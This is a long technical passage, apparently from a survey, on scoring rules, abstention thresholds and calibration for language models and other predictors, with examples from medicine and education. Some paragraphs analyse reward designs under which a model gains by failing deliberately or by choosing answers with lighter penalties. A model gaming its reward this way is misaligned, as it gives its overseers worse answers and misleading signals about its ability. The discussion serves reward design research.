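The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The safeguard now improved the score of every model at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so the researchers used a different safeguard for that case, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points, which shows that a developer can adapt a safeguard to a stated rule, but not that the original safeguard no longer reduces accuracy.

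Telling the models the rule also changed how they behaved when no safeguard was used. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.22 when it was, and the other three models improved too. As the stated threshold rose, the models abstained more often in all cases but one.

The four models abstained far too rarely. Without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Even these standards are lenient. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above 90% would normally get well over 90% of those answers right, because some would be near-certain.

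Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence, but it's unclear from the scores whether the models misjudged their chances or judged them well and failed to apply the rule. The researchers used each model's default settings, so the experiment was not a controlled comparison between companies. The OpenAI model may have been GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, since *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are better evidence about the scoring method than about current systems. The experiment involved no training, although other researchers have since used rewards of this kind to train models.

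### Choosing a threshold from data

The penalty formula requires someone to say how bad an error is compared with an abstention, which can be hard. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver, where it isn't clear how heavily to penalize a handover. A developer can avoid the problem by setting a maximum selective risk instead, as in the five-answer example.

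Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule. The system answers a question if its chance of error is below some cutoff and declines if it is above. If many questions are exactly at the cutoff, the system may have to answer a random selection of them. The same is true if the developer fixes the coverage and minimizes the risk.

However, the cutoff can be much looser than the limit. The model in the medicines example gave 400 answers at 0.97 confidence, 300 at 0.8 and 300 at 0.4. A developer who limits selective risk to 5% can release all 400 of the first group and about 53 of the second. About 23 of these 453 answers will be wrong, which is 5%, but each of the extra 53 has a 20% chance of being wrong. The pharmacist gains 160 units from the first group and loses about 160 on the extra answers, so the model is worth nothing to them. A limit on the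 average error rate lets safe answers make up for risky ones. A user who needs every answer to be worth relying on needs a threshold that applies to each answer.

Either kind of threshold also depends on the model's confidence scores, which may be wrong. If answers given at 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.95 lets through more errors than the scores suggest. The threshold can instead be set by testing the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used in training, and picking the threshold at which the error rate meets the target. But a small sample can meet the target by luck, and Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn in *When should we trust the annotation?* that a threshold chosen this way can produce an error rate above the target on new data.

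Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, "selection with guaranteed risk", allows for luck. For each candidate threshold, it counts the held-out answers above the threshold and the errors among them. It then works out how high the true error rate could be without making such a good result too unlikely. If there are n answers and no errors, the upper limit b on the error rate is the solution of

(1 − b)ⁿ = δ,

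where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The left side is the probability of getting n answers right in a row when the true error rate is b. With δ = 5% and 20 correct answers out of 20, b is about 14%. A perfect record on 20 questions is therefore compatible with an error rate well above 10%. To bring b down to 5%, the developer needs 59 correct answers in a row, or 93 answers with a single error.

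These numbers apply to one threshold that the developer chose in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the method divides δ among the thresholds it tries. It searches by repeatedly halving the range, which takes ten steps for 1,000 held-out questions. Each step then gets a δ of 0.5% instead of 5%, and a threshold with no errors above it needs 104 answers above it instead of 59.

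The guarantee holds for any confidence score, calibrated or not. Good coverage requires only that the score rank likely successes above likely failures. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image recognition with δ set at 0.1%. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% while answering for about 59% of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's top five guesses. The error rate on new images was 1.9%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the same 2% limit allowed coverage of only 21%.

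*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which a language model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, shows the judge the results and asks again, applying a second threshold to the new verdict. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and marks the case for a person to review.

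The researchers set the two thresholds on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and tested them on another 1,000, repeating this with 100 random splits. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. The search greatly increased coverage. With an error limit of 20%, one judge, Qwen3-8B, could rule on 7% of answers without the search and 82% with it, on a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google. Stricter limits reduced coverage. At 5%, no judge's coverage exceeded 21% on any dataset, and many judges accepted almost nothing.

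The guarantee is weaker than it first appears because Badshah and colleagues prove it for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while their main procedure searches many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. They also report a more cautious version that divides δ among all the pairs. An average over 100 splits can stay below the target even if some splits exceed it.

Any guarantee of this kind also depends on new questions resembling the held-out ones. Badshah and colleagues tested one way this could fail by repeating their web searches about three months later. The search engine returned many different pages, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rate below the target. A change in the questions themselves would be a harder test, because thresholds set on trivia questions offer no guarantee for medical ones.

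### What the view gives up

If a model only answers or abstains, the user can't tell how likely it was to be right on the questions it declined. At a threshold of 0.75, it abstains both when its best answer has a 70% chance of being right and when it has a 5% chance. The 70% answer might be a useful lead for someone with time to check it. The score also doesn't reward the model for tracking the difference, since both abstentions earn zero.

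Defenders of the view can reply that the user asked for an answer, not a probability. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday could name a date and state a confidence of 1 in 365, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Kalai and colleagues accept that confidence estimates can be useful, but think withholding doubtful answers may be better in many applications, particularly when users ignore warnings about low confidence. For those users, a wrong answer given at 40% confidence does the same harm as a wrong answer given at 95%.

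The reply is convincing when nobody will use the declined answers, but weaker when someone might. Jürgens and colleagues, for example, apply selection with guaranteed risk to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments into which a molecule breaks. Their system automatically accepts the safest identifications and keeps the rest as lower-confidence candidates, which an expert can examine. To decide which of these to examine first, the expert needs a confidence score that is informative below the threshold.

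The other difficulty is where the threshold comes from. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state one when they ask a model a question. Without one, the model must judge how much an error would matter, and they acknowledge that assessing different harms is hard. The developer could set a default, but the examples of the student and the pharmacist showed that one default can't suit everyone.

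Open rubrics offer a way round this, since each user can state a different penalty. But to handle every penalty correctly, a model needs accurate probabilities at every level where a user might set a threshold, including the low ones. If it answers a question at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but declines it at 0.9, we can infer that its confidence lies between 0.75 and 0.9, and asking at more thresholds would narrow the range further. The threshold view therefore requires less than full calibration only if the developer can rule out some thresholds in advance.

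## The case for honest scoring weighted towards high stakes

A developer can rarely rule out a threshold altogether, but may know that some matter more than others. The third position uses that knowledge to give each threshold a weight. Honest reporting still earns the best expected score, whatever the weights.

Suppose the model in the medicines example serves one student and one pharmacist, and its reward is the sum of their gains. As before, the student relies on answers with a stated confidence above 0.6 and loses 1.5 units if one is wrong, while the pharmacist relies on those above 0.95 and loses 19. Take an answer with an 80% chance of being correct. If the model states 0.8, only the student relies on it, and the average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If the model states 0.97, the pharmacist relies on it too and loses 3 units on average, so the reward falls to −2.5. If the model states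 0.5, neither relies on it and the reward is zero.

Honesty is best for both the student and the pharmacist, so it is also best for the sum of their gains and losses. Counting the pharmacist's gains and losses ten times over would multiply the penalty for errors around 0.95 by ten, but honesty would still be best.

### Scores as sums of threshold decisions

The same argument works for any collection of thresholds, as long as no weight is negative. Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of threshold decisions like these. Flores and colleagues trace this result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and, in its full form, to Schervish in 1989. Schervish called scoring rules "just a way of averaging all simple two-decision problems" into a bigger one.

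For a single threshold t in the sum, the penalty is t if the stated confidence c is above t and the answer is wrong, and 1 − t if c is below t and the answer is correct. When the true chance of being correct is p, relying on the answer has an expected penalty t − p higher than not relying on it, so relying is again worthwhile only when p is above t.

Now add up these penalties over all thresholds, with w(t) as the threshold weight. A correct answer incurs the penalties for thresholds above c, and a wrong answer those for thresholds below c:

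penalty if correct = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from c to 1

penalty if wrong = ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to c.

If every threshold has a weight of 1, the penalties are (1 − c)²/2 and c²/2, which is half the Brier score. If the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), one factor of the denominator cancels in each integral, and the penalties are −ln c and −ln(1 − c), which is the logarithmic score.

The sum also gives the expected penalty that a misstatement adds. If a model outputs c when the true chance is p, decisions based on c are wrong only at thresholds t between p and c. The added penalty is the integral of |t − p| w(t) over that range. If the weight is positive everywhere, every misstatement is penalized, so the score is strictly proper. A misstatement adds no penalty if the weight is zero throughout the range between p and c.

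Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, identify each proper scoring rule by its weight function. Choosing a score therefore means choosing weights, even if people don't realize it. The logarithmic score has a weight of 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99, and the weight rises just as steeply as the threshold approaches zero. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, objected that the logarithmic score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible, a value judgment he found unacceptable.

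The weights can change which forecaster scores better. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from four organizations. On the Brier score, a Korean agency did slightly better than Trinity College Dublin, with 0.184 against 0.193. On the logarithmic score, Trinity's penalty was 0.587, while the Korean agency's was infinite because it had been certain and wrong.

Doubling the penalty for wrong answers to discourage confident errors rewards a model for understating its confidence. If the penalty is 2c² for a wrong answer and (1 − c)² for a correct one, where c is the stated confidence, a model with an 80% chance of being correct gets the lowest average penalty by stating 67%. Putting weights on thresholds avoids this problem, because the true probability still leads to the best decision at each threshold.

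### A reward that counts only thresholds above 0.8

The scale from the threshold view is useful for training. On that scale, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). Tan and colleagues add up these rewards, weighted by w(t), over the thresholds t below the stated confidence c. A correct answer then earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to c, and a wrong one loses the integral of w(t) · t/(1 − t) over the same range.

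Suppose a developer cares only about thresholds above 0.8 and gives each of them a weight of 1, with no weight below. A confidence of 0.8 or less earns nothing, whether the answer is right or wrong. For a higher confidence, the rewards are

c − 0.8 for a correct answer, and

(c − 0.8) + ln((1 − c)/0.2) for a wrong one.

At a stated confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses about 0.59. The table shows the average reward for different true probabilities of being correct and different stated confidences.

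| True chance of being correct | States 0.8 or less | States 0.85 | States 0.9 | States 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.036 | −0.108 | −0.266 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.004 | −0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.081 |

When the true chance of being correct is above 0.8, stating that chance scores higher than stating any other. A model with a 90% chance of being correct scores 0.031 by stating 0.9, 0.011 by stating 0.95 and 0 by stating 0.8 or less.

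The incentives disappear below 0.8. A model with a 70% chance of being correct loses by claiming more than 0.8, but it scores zero whether it states 0.7, 0.2 or 0. A nonsense answer at low confidence also scores zero, so the model gains nothing from more effort unless that effort could lift its chance of being correct above 0.8.

This could be a serious fault in training. If a model attempts a hard question eight times and never states a confidence above 0.8, all eight attempts score zero, including any that were correct. The scores then do nothing to make the correct attempts more likely.

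One of two ways to repair the reward is to give the lower thresholds a small weight, such as 0.1. A model with a 60% chance of being correct then earns about 0.023 by stating 0.6, 0.016 by stating 0.3 and nothing by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove that a positive weight at every threshold makes honesty strictly best and makes the honest reward rise with the chance of being correct. However, the gap between 0.023 and 0.016 is small, and it's unclear from the mathematics whether a model would learn from it in noisy training.

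The other repair is a fixed bonus for any correct answer. A bonus of 0.1 would give the same model 0.06 on average for trying and nothing for deliberate failure, but its confidence statements below 0.8 would still carry no penalty. This suits a developer who wants the best possible answers and doesn't care about calibration at low confidence.

Tan and colleagues show that any reward that makes honesty optimal and never favors deliberate failure is a weighted sum of threshold rewards plus a bonus of zero or more for being correct. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has only the bonus and gives the threshold rewards no weight. The Brier penalty alone has a bonus of −1, so a model can gain by failing deliberately. RLCR adds a point for correctness, which raises the bonus to zero.

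A developer who asks for "equal weights" must also specify the scale. The penalty for an error is t in the first set of formulas and t/(1 − t) in this section's formulas. A weight of 1 on this scale therefore equals a weight of 1/(1 − t) on the first, which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. As a result, equal weights on this scale produce a different reward from RLCR. The reward is c and c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues place at the underconfident end of their range.

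### Certainty-based marking

Students have taken tests under a rule of this kind since the 1990s. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a scheme, now known as certainty-based marking, for medical students at University College London. After each answer, the student picks one of three certainty levels.

| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark when the chance of being right is p |
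|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

Level 2 has a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, or p > 2/3. Level 3 has a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, or p > 0.8. A student who is 75% sure can expect 0.75 marks at level 1, 1 mark at level 2 and 0.75 marks at level 3.

The scheme is a weighted sum with two thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds a mark for a right answer and takes away 2 for a wrong one, which is the reward for a threshold of 2/3. Moving to level 3 adds another mark or takes away another 4, which is the reward for a threshold of 0.8. Every right answer also earns one mark at any level, and this is the bonus that keeps students trying when they are unsure. Students don't have to distinguish a 20% chance of being right from a 60% chance, since both belong at level 1.

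Students seem able to use the scheme. Gardner-Medwin offered 376 true-or-false questions in physiology for revision before exams. Over 107 anonymous sessions, 56% of the answers at level 1 were right, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure is within the range where that level earns the most, and Gardner-Medwin concluded that the students were well calibrated on average. But if students had chosen level 3 only when their chance of being right was above 80%, their near-certain answers should have raised accuracy at that level well above 80%, not just to 83%. In four sessions, accuracy at level 3 was significantly below 80%, and no session showed significant underconfidence.

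Caution was the more common fault when the marks counted. In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006), Gardner-Medwin reports on 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. Students who had picked the wrong level for their accuracy received extra marks to make up for it. The correction exceeded 2% for overconfidence in 3.1% of papers and for underconfidence in 18%. The scheme makes honesty optimal on average, but a student who fears a bad result may still prefer the safer level. (A language model in training has no such fear unless its reward creates one.)

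The certainty-based marks also measured knowledge better than a count of right answers. When they replaced the count, the correlation between students' scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.43 to 0.56 in the bottom third of each class. Certainty-based marks on one half of the questions also predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the count from the first half did. These figures include corrections for poor choices of certainty level, so they may overstate how well the uncorrected marks perform.

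Students found the marks discouraging, because someone who gets 80% of the answers right typically earns only half the maximum. Gardner-Medwin's *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (2013) therefore suggests reporting ordinary accuracy with a small bonus or deduction for the choice of levels. This kept nearly all the gain in reliability.

Results at other universities have been more modest. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, tested the scheme on 389 first-year students in the Netherlands. It had no effect on exam scores, although each student had used it in only one of 13 practice modules. Of the 159 who answered a survey, 43% wanted to use it again and 33% did not.

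*The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022), a study in Ljubljana, found that 78% of students thought the scheme fair and 94% thought it useful, but nearly half of the 89 participants had not completed the questionnaires. Average scores hardly changed, but many students moved up or down the ranking. Three students worried that the scheme would disadvantage those who were overly self-critical. The underconfidence in the London exams suggests this worry is reasonable. Teachers can now use the same three levels and marks in the online learning platform Moodle.

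### Training on a spread of thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from ByteDance, applied the weighted sum to a language model. The researchers first tried stating a threshold in each prompt, but this failed. They then had the model answer every question and state its confidence. A program calculated what each response would have earned at each threshold, counting it as an abstention if the confidence was below the threshold, and averaged the results.

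The rescaled rewards are 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. Answering is still the better choice exactly when the chance of being correct is above the threshold t, but a wrong answer never loses more than 1 point. On the earlier scale, a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.99 loses 99 points.

The researchers tried two distributions of thresholds. An even spread from 0 to 1 gives the RLCR reward, as He and colleagues' calculation also showed. The other distribution weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), cut off just short of 0 and 1, and gives a logarithmic type of reward that emphasizes both ends of the scale.

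They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an openly available model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in a well-known American mathematics competition. The table's last column compares the model's ratio of correct to wrong answers when it abstains below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds, with its ratio when it answers everything. The factors are calculated from the published logarithms.

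| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ratio of correct to wrong answers multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Trained with evenly spread thresholds | 39.5% | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| Trained with thresholds concentrated at both ends | 36.4% | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, without this training | 68.0% | 0.16 | 1.2 |

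Both distributions reduced the calibration error by about two thirds compared with training on correctness alone, and neither lowered accuracy. GPT-5 solved far more problems than the small model, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were correct. However, the small model was trained to state its confidence on thousands of mathematics problems, while GPT-5 was not trained for this task.

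Abstaining improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers more when the threshold distribution had its weight at the ends, and the same was true on two easier sets of competition problems. With evenly spread thresholds, the model was better at telling its successes from its failures. On BeyondAIME, it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, against 85% with the weight at the ends. One would expect this trade-off if a model can't be accurate everywhere and the weights determine where it is least accurate.

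This is weak evidence for weighting the top of the scale in particular. The second distribution puts as much weight near 0 as near 1. The researchers also used a different training algorithm for it because learning was more stable, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. The ratio in the last column is also an incomplete measure, since it would stay the same if a model halved every confidence level it stated.

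The results were much worse outside mathematics. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, the version trained with evenly spread thresholds was right 5.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.46. Wu and colleagues stress that the error was 0.82 before training and that Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of about 0.45. But as with RLCR on the same questions, the error was mostly overclaiming. Their published figures imply that a user who relied on every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5 would have accepted wrong answers to more than 40% of the questions. GPT-5's calibration error on the same questions was 0.10.

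Some of what the small model learned in training clearly carried over to the new subject, since its confidence separated correct from wrong answers better than before. Its high confidence was still not trustworthy there, however. Weights can penalize confident errors more heavily, but only on the kinds of question included in training.

### The weighted Brier score in medicine

Medical statisticians use threshold weights to compare models that have already been trained. In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) object that the ordinary Brier score does not account for what doctors do with a forecast. Their score is the weighted sum from the start of this section, with weights that reflect how patients and doctors value different errors.

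One of their examples concerns men with prostate cancer who have regular biopsies to check whether the cancer has become more dangerous. A biopsy is invasive and can cause an infection, but skipping one can mean missing a dangerous cancer. If missing a dangerous cancer is seven times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the biopsy is worthwhile when the risk is above 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%. The high stakes are therefore near the bottom of the scale, which here measures the risk of an event rather than confidence in an answer.

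Patients differ in how they weigh an infection against a missed cancer, so Zhu and colleagues spread the weight around a risk of 12.5% instead of placing it all there. They use beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose peak and width the designer can adjust. One of their distributions puts 95% of the weight below a risk of 43%, and a narrower one puts 95% below 33%.

An artificial example shows the effect of the weights. Two models start from the same accurate risks. One overstates the risks above 50%, and the other understates those below 50%, so a 30% risk appears as about 14%. The errors mirror each other, and both models have an ordinary Brier score of 0.1068, compared with 0.0996 for accurate risks. (Zhu and colleagues halve the usual score.) With more weight on low thresholds, the first model scores 0.1077, barely worse than the 0.1068 for accurate risks, while the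 second scores 0.1227. If a doctor used a threshold of 20%, only the second model would lead to missed biopsies.

They also compared two models on the records of 1,612 prostate patients, adding some simulated data so that one model was better calibrated and the other was slightly better at ranking patients by risk. The second model overstated low risks. The first model had a better ordinary Brier score, but the difference could have been due to chance. It scored clearly better with both sets of low-threshold weights, because the second model's errors were in the range where doctors decide about biopsies.

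### Who chooses the weights

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to choose the weights, and a poor choice can hide the errors that matter. Zhu and colleagues show this themselves with deliberately unreasonable weights that treat unnecessary biopsies as worse than missed cancers. Under those weights, the two prostate models score almost the same.

They suggest showing each doctor a series of patients with their estimated risks and asking whether to treat them. The decisions reveal the thresholds that the doctors use. The exact curve may not matter much, since the wide and narrow weights led to the same conclusions about the prostate models. But Flores and colleagues point out that few doctors have any intuition for the width of a beta distribution, and that Zhu and colleagues give no procedure for setting it.

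Flores and colleagues would ask only for a lower and an upper limit on how common the disease will be, as in the clinic example. Experts can supply these limits more easily than a curve. The score is averaged over the range between them on a logarithmic scale of odds, so one patient in 1,000 is about halfway between one in 100 and one in 10,000. It leaves out errors that don't affect decisions within the range, which is reasonable when comparing finished models. As a training reward, it would do nothing to correct those errors, a problem it would share with the reward that counted only thresholds above 0.8.

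Someone comparing models can sometimes avoid choosing weights. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold as a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster scores better under every proper scoring rule. In the solar flare comparison, the US agency NOAA beat the Korean agency in this way. When two curves cross, however, the winner depends on the weights. Training always requires choosing weights, because every response needs a single reward.

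Choosing the wrong weights does less harm than choosing the wrong threshold. If a developer puts most of the weight near 0.95 and a student needs only 0.6, the student still receives a probability, and training still rewarded the model somewhat for making it accurate. With a fixed threshold of 0.95, the same student would receive no answer whenever the model's confidence was below 0.95. This advantage holds only if the developer leaves some weight at every level a user might need.

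The weights can also vary by question. A developer could put heavier weights near the top of the confidence scale for a question about an elevator's capacity than for one about an acronym. Honesty would remain optimal as long as the developer set the weights before the model responded. If they depended on its answer, the model could gain by choosing an answer with lighter penalties.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) relies on the same condition to score AI agents on multi-step tasks. The agent states its chance of eventual success at each step, and the evaluator sets weights for thresholds and steps in advance. The default step weights give the first of ten steps ten times the weight of the last, because an early misjudgment can affect everything that follows. One set of threshold weights in the paper peaks at a 25% chance of success,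 which would suit a supervisor who lets an agent continue unless it is likely to fail. A supervisor of an agent that can do expensive damage would want the peak much higher.

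## The case for deliberate underconfidence

Threshold weights penalize confident errors heavily, but whatever the training, some confidence numbers will be slightly too high and others slightly too low, and the developer can't tell which. Allikivi and colleagues therefore propose "cautious calibration", which makes every stated probability a lower bound on the true one.

The method does not change the trained model. Like ordinary post-hoc calibration, it uses held-out cases to convert the model's raw scores into probabilities, but it aims for probabilities below the best estimate.

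### When a small overestimate is ruinous

Allikivi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that estimates how likely the road ahead is to be clear and chooses its speed accordingly. A higher speed saves more time if the road is clear and does far more damage if it isn't. In their model, the user picks a risk level r, gains r if the prediction is right and loses rᵏ if it is wrong, where k sets how steeply losses grow. If the true probability of being right is c, the average outcome is

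c · r − (1 − c) · rᵏ,

and the best risk level is r = (c / (k(1 − c)))^(1/(k − 1)).

With k = 2, the best risk level is c/(2(1 − c)). If the true probability is 0.98, the best level is 24.5 and the average outcome is 0.98 × 24.5 − 0.02 × 24.5² ≈ 12.0. A user who trusts an estimate of 0.97 takes a risk of 16.2 and averages 10.6, while one who trusts an estimate of 0.99 takes a risk of 49.5 and loses 0.5 on average. The table repeats the calculation for other true probabilities.

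| True probability | Outcome with the exact estimate | Estimate 0.01 too low | Estimate 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.95 | 4.51 | 4.37 | 4.20 |
| 0.98 | 12.0 | 10.6 | −0.5 |
| 0.985 | 16.2 | 13.5 | −50.5 |

Overconfidence does damage because the best risk level rises as the chance of error falls. If the correct estimate is 0.98, an estimate of 0.99 halves the apparent chance of error, so the user doubles the risk. That doubles the possible gain but quadruples the possible loss. In this version of the model, taking half the ideal risk gives up a quarter of the best outcome, while taking twice the ideal risk gives up all of it.

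At 0.9, an error of 0.01 hardly matters in either direction. The model therefore supports understating confidence for near-certain predictions, and Allikivi and colleagues consider only probabilities of 0.9 and above. The model also assumes that the user keeps raising the stakes as confidence rises, but the pharmacist from the medicines example can only rely on an answer or look it up. If an answer has a stated confidence of 0.99 but a 94% chance of being right, the pharmacist loses just 0.2 units on average.

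### Building a lower bound

Suppose a model was right in 999 of 1,000 held-out cases with similar scores. The best estimate of its accuracy on such cases is 99.9%, but its true accuracy may be lower. A one-sided confidence interval rules out the true probabilities that would make such a good record very unlikely. If the true probability were 99.3%, the model would get 999 or more right only about 1% of the time. Allikivi and colleagues would therefore state 99.3%. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the same reasoning to guarantee an error rate, but they apply it to all the answers above a threshold. Cautious calibration needs a bound at every score.

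To decide which cases to count, the researchers sort the held-out cases by score and assume that a higher score never means a lower true probability. They then find the bound for each case by counting successes among that case and the 1,999 just below it. Since none of those has a higher true probability, including them can only make the bound more conservative. A simpler method sorts the scores into bins and gives each bin a single bound. If half the cases in a bin have a true probability of 0.95 and half have 0.99, a bound of 0.96 is safe for the bin as a whole but too high for the cases at 0.95.

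The researchers tested the method on artificial data because the true probabilities in real data are unknown. They generated 100 relationships between score and probability, with all probabilities between 0.9 and 1, and drew 500 sets of 10,000 cases from each. They set the method to allow at most 1% of its bounds to exceed the true probability, and checked one random case per set. The cautious estimate was too high 0.2% of the time and the binned bound 2% of the time. Three ordinary methods (isotonic, logistic and beta calibration) were too high 50% to 55% of the time.

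An ordinary method should be too high about half the time, so this result mostly confirms that each method works as intended. The outcomes in the risk-level model are more informative. The 1st-percentile outcome in each set of predictions was never negative with cautious calibration, while the ordinary methods sometimes produced large losses. The binned bounds did too, apparently because those bounds were far too high on the rare occasions when they failed.

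Part of the cautious method's benefit came from a cap on its confidence. Even 2,000 successes in a row support a bound of only about 0.998, so the method never assigns a higher value. When the researchers capped the ordinary methods at the same value, their losses shrank considerably. A developer who mainly fears claims of near-certainty could get some of the protection by adding such a cap.

### Testing only for overconfidence

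A developer who accepts underconfident predictions also needs a calibration test that passes them. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) provides such tests for systems that predict quantities, such as a temperature or a robot's position. These systems predict intervals instead of a single probability, and 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% intervals. If fewer do, the intervals are too narrow and the system is overconfident.

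Suppose a system makes 100 independent predictions with 90% intervals. An ordinary two-sided test, with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a calibrated system, passes it if 84 to 95 outcomes fall inside the intervals. The one-sided version passes it if 85 to 100 do, so it accepts a system with all 100 outcomes inside its intervals, even though that system is almost certainly underconfident.

The second change is a tolerance band. With enough data, a test will fail any system that isn't perfect. If 89% of outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals, a test on 10,000 predictions will almost always detect the missing percentage point, which may not matter. Valentin therefore lets the engineer set an acceptable shortfall, typically between 1 and 5 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the system fails only if the data show that fewer than 88% of outcomes fall inside the intervals.

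Valentin tried both changes on a year of daily temperature forecasts. A two-sided test rejected the forecaster because its predictions were slightly off-centre. A one-sided test that checked 18 interval widths separately also rejected the forecaster, but passed it when given a tolerance of 2 points. A more powerful one-sided test passed it without a tolerance. The intervals were wide enough for a safety engineer, although a meteorologist would still want to correct the bias.

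The robot example shows how a one-sided test can run while a system is in use. A simulated robot wandered with a slight drift that its navigation software did not account for. The software represented its uncertainty as a cloud of 500 possible positions. At each step, the monitor picked a random direction and checked whether the robot's true position along it fell inside the cloud's 90% interval. It then multiplied a running score by a number below 1 for a hit and above 1 for a miss. If the test is designed to detect coverage of 80%, for example, a hit multiplies the score by 8/9 and a miss doubles it. The chance that a calibrated system ever pushes the score above 20 is at most 5%, so the monitor can raise an alarm at that point without waiting for a fixed number of steps.

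Valentin ran the simulation 20 times at each of three levels of drift, for 500 steps each time.

| Drift, compared with the baseline | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 of 20 | none |
| Same | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Double | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Alarms became more frequent and came sooner as the drift grew, but the monitor raised no alarm in 11 of the 20 runs with the most drift. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

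When data are scarce, a dangerous system can easily pass the one-sided test. With only ten predictions, a system passes if at least seven outcomes fall inside its 90% intervals, so one whose intervals contain just 70% of outcomes would pass about two times in three. Under cautious calibration, a short record produces a low bound instead, which is a better default for a safety case.

If a system fails, Valentin recommends widening all its intervals until it passes. This makes the robot's motion-planning software more cautious but worsens performance. The one-sided test sets no limit on the widening, so a robot that reported it could be anywhere would never trigger the alarm. Detecting excessive widening requires a separate measure, such as the one in *V-ECE* (2026), which splits calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

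### Putting a price on both kinds of error

One way to limit caution is to penalize it. Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, penalize forecasts in proportion to their error, at one rate when the forecast is too high and another when it is too low. In their cancer example, the rate for underestimating the risk is five times the rate for overestimating it. A forecast of 70% then receives a penalty of 0.1 if the true risk is 60%, and 0.5 if it is 80%.

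If the forecaster knew the true risk, stating it would cost nothing, so the unequal costs matter only because of uncertainty. Yang and Bi prove that the best forecast is a particular quantile of the plausible values for the true risk. The quantile is the cost of underprediction divided by the sum of the two costs, which here is 5/6. The forecaster should state a number with about an 83% chance of being at or above the true risk. (The cautious direction is upwards here because the number measures the chance of a disease.)

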